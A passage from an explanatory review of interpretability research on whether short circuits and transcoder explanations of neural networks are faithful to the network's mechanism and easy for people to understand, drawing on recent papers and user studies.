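Gao's team replied that the evidence on attention patterns and changing roles was "very crisp", but that zero ablation had generally given larger circuits than mean ablation in their own experiments. Nobody has explained this difference, which limits how far Drori's results apply to the original circuits. Drori thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes with that method.

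### What this says about sparse training

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. Sparse networks may have simpler mechanisms, or the search may just find better shortcuts in them. To find out, someone would have to repeat the comparison between sparse and dense networks with a search that rewards faithfulness.

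Gao and colleagues have evidence for their circuits besides size. They ran tests that deleted circuits, and they used the bracket-counting circuit to make correct predictions about new prompts. The deletion test is weaker evidence than the predictions, because Drori's pronoun circuit with uniform attention would probably pass it too. The nodes that circuit keeps carry the name's gender, which the full network also needs.

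Drori also checked whether circuits contained the 20 nodes whose individual ablation raised the loss most. All the circuits did badly. But the missing nodes often had dense activations with no clear meaning, and they may act much like a constant, only keeping the network's activations in their normal range. Drori therefore doesn't trust this check as a measure of faithfulness.

Removing weights after training has a different effect from training with few weights. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned the weights of trained vision transformers and found that circuits then took up a larger share of the nodes. Counting edges makes these circuits look smaller. They held roughly 24% of the surviving weights, compared with 22.8% in the dense network, so if only 30% of the weights survive, the pruned network's circuit has about a third as many edges as the dense network's. The edge count can therefore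 fall just because pruning deleted edges, even when the computation involves more of the network.

### Transcoders that skip steps

Learned replacements for a network's layers can also produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the network's. This is a particular risk for cross-layer transcoders because their features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) trains one on a hand-built network with a known mechanism. The network has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 1 or −1. Its first layer checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and one neuron in its second layer fires if both are true.

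The transcoder reproduced both layers exactly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly. An interchange intervention shows that this circuit leaves out a step in the model's computation. On the input (1, 1, 1, −1), the answer is no because $a$ and $b$ are equal. If we replace the first layer's signal with the one indicating that $a$ and $b$ differ, the real second-layer neuron fires. The transcoder's circuit predicts no change, because its answer comes straight from the inputs.

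The usual sparsity penalties favor this shortcut. Some count only active features, so a feature that writes to four layers gets the same penalty as one that writes to a single layer. Others use the length of a feature's output vectors joined end to end. A feature that writes one unit to each of four layers then gets a penalty of $\sqrt4=2$, while four separate features would get a total of 4. The circuit that skips a step can therefore score better than the correct one on a plot of active features against error.

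Real language models show similar signs. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, ordinary transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which helped the model continue the MIT software license with "sell". Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no such features, and its circuit suggested that the model had simply memorized the text. This evidence is weaker than that from the toy network, because nobody knows the true mechanism and the ordinary transcoders could have added a step that the model doesn't use.

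*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a replacement model built for one prompt matches the original exactly on that prompt because it includes error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoders miss. Its distortion on that prompt is therefore zero by construction, so the match doesn't show that a circuit describes the model correctly.

A transcoder can also misdescribe a single layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) trained transcoders on a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. When one input, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature just for that input. Using one feature is sparser than using three, but the layer doesn't treat this input specially.

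Such a feature could output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ in each of the first three places. This matches the real layer at (1, 1, 1), but if $x_2$ drops to 0.5, the feature outputs 0.5 in all three places, while the real layer outputs 1, 0.5 and 1. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output responds to a small change in each input. This removed the memorized feature almost completely. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where superposition adds many small responses that an explanation should leave out.

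### When KL divergence prefers the worse circuit

KL divergence at least compares a circuit with the model, but it can still rank circuits wrongly. Geng and colleagues tested pairs of equally large circuits, and in 13% to 24% of the pairs, the circuit with lower KL divergence matched the model's answers less often than the other. To rule out the search as the cause, they also made circuits by swapping parts in and out of published ones. KL divergence under resampling misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of these pairs on four language-model tasks. On the task of completing a range of years, switching to zero ablation raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with lower KL divergence was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate than the other.

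Under resampling, the mistakes were usually small. For circuits from search methods, the average loss in a misranked pair was between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. Each test used 100 prompts with three replacement draws, so one point is about three answers on most of the tasks. In many pairs, the difference that made one circuit count as worse may well have been due to chance. The 13% to 24% range is therefore probably too high an estimate of serious errors.

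Changing the formula didn't solve the problem. On the language-model tasks, logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and the difference in probabilities misranked 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence. Changing the circuit's inputs helped more. In 60 of 100 persistent cases, restoring the intact network's signals to about 5% of the eligible receiving nodes reversed the ranking. But a circuit can agree with the model's answers without having the right mechanism, so these experiments don't show how often KL divergence gives a false explanation the better score.

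### Several mechanisms in one circuit

A faithful circuit may also combine mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two tasks in equal numbers and searched for one circuit. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, each circuit had 5% of the edges. The table gives their faithfulness on a scale where the full model scores 1:

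| Prompts used in the search | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Nothing in the last row reveals that the circuit has two mechanisms. Only 2% of its edges were missing from both single-task circuits.

The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote task variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Among 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. These failures show that the circuits don't explain the whole task. They are weaker evidence that the model uses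 separate mechanisms, because a search can also miss parts of a shared mechanism that its prompts don't require. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for each prompt, then finding a circuit for each group.

### Several circuits for one mechanism

Circuits with different edges don't necessarily implement different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. Edges specific to one frequency range also helped in the others, although the circuits looked specialized for different frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between frequency ranges also worked. Repeated runs in the same range also produced different circuits that did the same thing.

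To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the group trained small transformers to follow two rules that used separate parts of the network. The tests distinguished the two rules. On the copying task, the tests could have missed accuracy differences of up to about 1 to 3 percentage points.

Part of a circuit's description length may carry no information about the network. If 1,024 circuits are equally small and equally faithful, as in the earlier example with ten OR gates, then ten of the bits used to name one of them record an arbitrary choice by the search.

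### The lookup-table decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a lookup table for a network's weights that reproduces the network's outputs exactly on every training input but explains nothing. The table has one component for each input, plus a leftover that is labeled as never needed and makes everything sum to the real weights. We could build the table from a list of the network's outputs and would need to look at the network's internals only to calculate the leftover.

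The one-weight network $f(x)=3x$, with training inputs 1 and 2, shows the problem. The table has a component of 3 for each input and a leftover of −3, which add up to the real weight of 3. On the first input, using only that input's component gives the correct output, 3. Turning on the second component as well gives 6, although that component is supposed to be irrelevant to this input.

The table therefore fails the requirement that unneeded components must be removable in any combination, not only all together. Testing on new inputs would also detect a table built from training data, but not one that covered every possible input.

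### What remains at zero distortion

Let $T$ be a set of tests, which can include prompts and interventions, and let $Z_T$ be the set of explanations with zero distortion on all of them. Adding tests can shrink $Z_T$ but never enlarge it. Same-gender prompts remove the wrong pronoun rule, and an internal swap removes the transcoder that skips a step. Those failures occur because the distortion measure includes too few tests, so we can fix them by adding more. We can't fix a failure of identifiability this way, because several explanations remain in $Z_T$ even after we add every test that the framework allows.

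Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps is an extreme case, because under its assumptions no interchange intervention can rule out any algorithm that solves the task. Limiting the map's length narrows the choice of algorithms by favoring simpler maps, but it adds no evidence about the network.

Shortness doesn't always break the tie either. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers unchanged. Its weight matrix has at least two decompositions into rank-one components:

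$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first decomposition has one component for each number, and the second has one for their sum and one for their difference. Both are exact and equally long. If every input needs both components in either decomposition, even an adversary has no unneeded component to remove. Inputs with only one nonzero number would be a reason to prefer the first decomposition, because it would need one component for them and the second would need two. Without such inputs, we can justify at most a single rank-two component.

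## Whether shorter explanations are easier to understand

An accurate explanation is of little use to someone who can't follow it. Gao and colleagues treat circuit size as a proxy for interpretability. The usual argument for this is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, and a shorter explanation contains fewer things, so it is easier to understand. The claim about memory is well supported, but an explanation with fewer bits doesn't always contain fewer things. The argument also assumes that readers who can hold an explanation in mind can work out what follows from it.

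### Working memory and Occam's razor

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. The limit is on the number of familiar units rather than the number of bits, so an item can be large if the person already knows it. For example, the digits 149217761945 are twelve items at first sight, but only three to someone who notices the dates 1492, 1776 and 1945.

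Within interpretability, the best evidence that shorter explanations are easier to understand comes from Gao and colleagues' circuits. The quote circuit fits in a small drawing, and the researchers used the bracket-counting circuit to predict errors in the full network. But they chose circuits that looked simple, so we can't infer from these successes how quickly understanding declines as circuits grow.

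People also often cite Occam's razor, which favors the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well because the simpler one is more likely to be true or to hold for new data. But a true explanation can still be hard to follow, so the razor doesn't show that shorter explanations are easier to understand.

### Compressed descriptions and logical depth

If we take brevity to its limit, the description becomes unreadable. Let $p$ be the shortest program that produces $x$, and suppose a program $q$ prints $p$. Then "run $q$, then run whatever it prints" also produces $x$, and its length is $|q|+c$ for some constant $c$. No program for $x$ is shorter than $p$, so

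$$|q|\ge|p|-c .$$

The shortest program is almost impossible to compress. Any pattern a reader could notice in it would have allowed a shorter program, so the program looks much like a series of coin flips.

A shorter description of a circuit can also be harder to understand. In a network with a million edges, listing the nine edges of the quote circuit one by one takes about 180 bits. The subset code takes only 161 because it gives the circuit's position in a numbered list of all nine-edge circuits. That position is a number of up to 49 digits, and a reader would have to convert it back into edges to learn anything from it.

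Short descriptions can also take a long time to unpack. The physicist Charles Bennett called this property logical depth. In a common version of the definition, the depth of $x$ is the running time of the fastest program that is within $s$ bits of the shortest:

$$\mathrm{depth}_s(x)=\min\{T(p): p \text{ produces } x,\ |p|\le K(x)+s\}.$$

A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is shallow too, since its shortest program just contains the string and prints it. A table of perfect chess moves is presumably deep. The rules and an exhaustive search fit in a short program, but the search would take longer than anyone could wait.

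Trained networks may also be deep, in the sense that a short description of one can take a lot of computation to expand. For someone who has the training data and the same hardware, the training script and random seed describe the weights exactly. The script and seed might take a few hundred thousand bits, compared with about a billion for the weights of GPT-2 Small at 8 bits each. But the reader would have to repeat the whole training run to get the weights, and would then know no more about how they work. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computation and so model people poorly. They point to a recent alternative, epiplexity, which is meant to capture the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract.

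### Understanding features separately

Ayonrinde and colleagues concluded that compression alone wasn't enough and added a second requirement, independent additivity. If $z_1, z_2,\dots$ are the active features of a sparse autoencoder and $e$ is the explanation of what they represent, then

$$e\Bigl(\sum_i z_i\Bigr)\approx\sum_i e(z_i).$$

Someone who understands each feature separately should understand them all together. The explanation of "big", "blue" and "ball" is then "big blue ball". Without this property, a reader might have to consider every combination. The GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs of features, far too many to learn.

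A linear decoder meets the requirement because each feature adds its own vector to the output. A nonlinear decoder may compress activations further, but one feature's effect can then depend on the others. Tree-shaped dictionaries also meet the requirement because a reader can learn each tree separately.

Additivity can make explanations longer. In the earlier example of two features, A and B, that usually occur together, encoding them separately takes about a quarter of a bit more per input than encoding them jointly, but it lets the reader consider A without thinking about B.

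The requirement also applies only to how features combine to rebuild the activations. Later layers are nonlinear, so if one computes "A and B", changing A has an effect only when B is present. Ayonrinde and colleagues hope readers could predict what changing one feature will do without understanding the others, but a linear decoder can't guarantee this for the rest of the network.

### Other virtues of an explanation

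The 2025 paper *Evaluating Explanations* collects a wider set of virtues from the philosophy of science, including three kinds of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions (parsimony), its length in bits (conciseness), and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can conflict, as in the dictionary with one feature for every possible GPT-2 input, which needs only one active feature instead of 65 but takes more bits per token.

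Besides accuracy and simplicity, the list includes:

- Fruitfulness, or success on data that wasn't available when someone devised the explanation.
- Co-explanation, or accounting for several observations together better than for each one alone.
- Falsifiability, or making predictions that could turn out to be wrong.
- Nomologicity, or appealing to general laws.
- Being hard to vary, so that no small change would improve the explanation.

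The paper defines the last of these as being at a local maximum of

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ is the complexity of explanation $E$. If $k$ is a code length in the same units as the logarithm, this is the total length of a two-part MDL message with its sign reversed. An explanation is therefore hard to vary if no small edit shortens the message.

According to the paper, circuit research does poorly on co-explanation because it usually explains one behavior at a time. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, contribute to many tasks. An account of them may be longer than a circuit for any one task, but the reader doesn't have to relearn the same mechanism for each task.

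The paper presents all these virtues as signs that an explanation is true. None of them directly measures how easily a person can understand the explanation. Measuring that requires experiments with readers.

### Experiments with human readers

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the length of explanations while controlling for what readers already knew. They invented rules about the food and medicine that different aliens need, such as "if it is rainy, give dairy or vegetables". Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact would change the answer. They recruited 900 people for six experiments but analyzed 52 to 70 in each, mainly because many failed the practice questions.

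| Change to the explanation | Added response time |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9–13 seconds |

Lengthening the explanation from 2 lines to 10 added only 8 to 9 seconds. After correction for multiple tests, the effect of length was significant in just one of the two settings, while the effect of new concepts was significant in both. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, but participants had been told to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty would have shown up mostly as extra time.

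The result for named concepts is evidence against using description length to measure how easy an explanation is to understand. Defining a concept once and reusing its name is a standard way to compress a text, but here it slowed readers down. Readers had little opportunity to benefit from the names, though, because each concept appeared only twice and every question was about a new alien. The result may not hold for an interpretability researcher who uses the term "induction head" hundreds of times.

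The kind of question mattered more than the length of the explanation. In the length experiments, readers took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a changed fact would change the answer than to make a prediction. The rules were the same length, but readers had to work out more from them to answer the first kind of question, which is a small-scale version of logical depth.

Newer studies also have mixed results. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with an equation that predicts loan defaults from 42 features. They cut it to seven features, then rewrote the shorter equation as a verbal rule, a scorecard and a checklist. Their 36 respondents found all three easier than the shorter equation, but they answered 92% to 100% of comprehension questions correctly whichever form they saw. The respondents never saw the 42-feature equation, so the study compares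 formats more than lengths. The verbal rule and checklist also ranked loans by risk less accurately than the seven-feature equation. On a scale where random ranking scores about 0.10, the equation scored 0.885, the verbal rule 0.642 and the checklist 0.300.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a user study of recommendations for groups, found that more complex explanations didn't significantly change understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asked people to predict a model's behavior from scores for how much each input feature mattered. More accurate scores didn't necessarily lead to better predictions. If that holds more widely, people may not benefit from a more accurate explanation even when it is short enough to read.

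These studies suggest that the length of an explanation affects understanding less than the number of new concepts in it and the effort of drawing conclusions from it. But all the explanations tested were far simpler than a circuit in a language model, so the studies provide little evidence about whether a circuit with 100 edges is easier to understand than one with 1,600.

### Pruned vision models

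Without human readers, researchers can at least check whether networks with fewer connections have parts that are easier to label. *Sparse but Not Simpler* did this for the pruned image classifiers described earlier, which were trained further after pruning to recover accuracy. Their circuits had fewer weights but slightly more nodes than the original network's.

The study measured how well the most important neurons for a class of images distinguished that class from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.853 in the original network and 0.791 after 70% pruning. The pruned network had also had extra training, which accounts for the whole drop. A network with the same training but no pruning scored 0.773, so pruning reversed part of the loss. For features from sparse autoencoders, the score fell from 0.687 to 0.673 with the extra training alone, and to 0.661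 with pruning as well. Across 100 classes, changes in circuit size had no clear relationship with changes in any of these scores.

Removing most of the weights didn't make the parts consistently more selective. This is only modest evidence against the link between size and understanding, because a selective neuron isn't necessarily easy to understand and the number of nodes barely changed. These networks also had most of their weights removed after training, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their networks to work with few weights.

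### Explanations of single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested Gao's approach more directly. They asked whether a short description could predict where in ordinary text a single weight matters, instead of choosing a behavior and finding its circuit.

They set one weight to zero and found the places where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify where the weight matters. To test a function $f$, they restored the weight only where $f$ was true and calculated

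$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing-\mathrm{CE}_0}.$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ is true. If removing the weight adds 0.0004 nats and restoring it where $f$ is true leaves 0.0001 nats of that increase, recovery is 75%, the minimum for a pass. Restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. $f$ also could be true at no more than half of all positions, because otherwise a function that was always true would pass.

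The strictest version of the test used ten new samples of text and required a reliably high average score:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse network | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense network | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

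These are percentages of nonzero weights. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The four models ranked in the same order when three other language models wrote the functions, although the pass rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points.

The functions were short for every model, typically no more than four lines, so sparse networks got better results without longer descriptions. Short descriptions were true of more of their weights, which is good evidence that sparse training makes individual parts easier to describe.

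The descriptions cover when a weight matters but don't explain what it computes. For example, one weight in Gao's network matters at the words "import" and "from", but we don't learn what the network does with them. The functions mostly checked one or two neighboring tokens and couldn't easily express a condition such as being inside an open string, which the quote circuit depends on. Even if every weight passed, a reader would have tens of thousands of short descriptions but no account of how the weights work together.

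### What the reader already knows

A description can be shorter when the reader knows more, and this applies to people as well as to formal codes. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed 73 participants pairs of equally good ways to pack items into bins and asked which was easier to understand. People preferred solutions with simpler contents in each bin, but their preferences were more strongly associated with whether a solution was displayed in order of size and how close it was to what a simple greedy method would produce. Someone who knows such a method can remember a solution as "the usual way, except for one item", however many items there are. The study measured how easy the solutions seemed, not how well people understood them.

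Professional background matters too. In Lumadjeng and colleagues' study, respondents from finance chose the verbal rule as the most practical in 57% of cases and a point-based form in 29%, while AI researchers chose the verbal rule in 18% and a point-based form in 72%. The exact figures are uncertain because only 14 respondents were from finance and 20 were AI researchers.

The right length also depends on what the reader wants to know. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" needs only two: the agent had its own card and preferred using it. Winikoff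 found some evidence that people preferred these narrower answers and felt they understood more. In some situations, a full explanation was worse than none. Testing a circuit against a partner prompt narrows the question in a similar way, from why the model closes a string to why it uses a double quote instead of a single one.

Sometimes readers need a longer explanation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the example of Bob, who finds some of his milk gone and knows that at least one of his two roommates took it. If both did, an explanation that names only one is shorter and still true, but Bob can't tell from it whether to confront the other. The paper also cites psychological research in which people often preferred explanations with more causes.

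Readers may also know enough to do well on a test of understanding without any explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Given only the task and the names of the possible answers, the language models matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a reader who always gave the right answer would have matched it only 50% of the time. Scoring 70% requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors, which the language models apparently did because they and the classifiers tend to make similar mistakes. An AI reader's success with a short explanation is therefore evidence for the explanation only if the same reader does worse without it.
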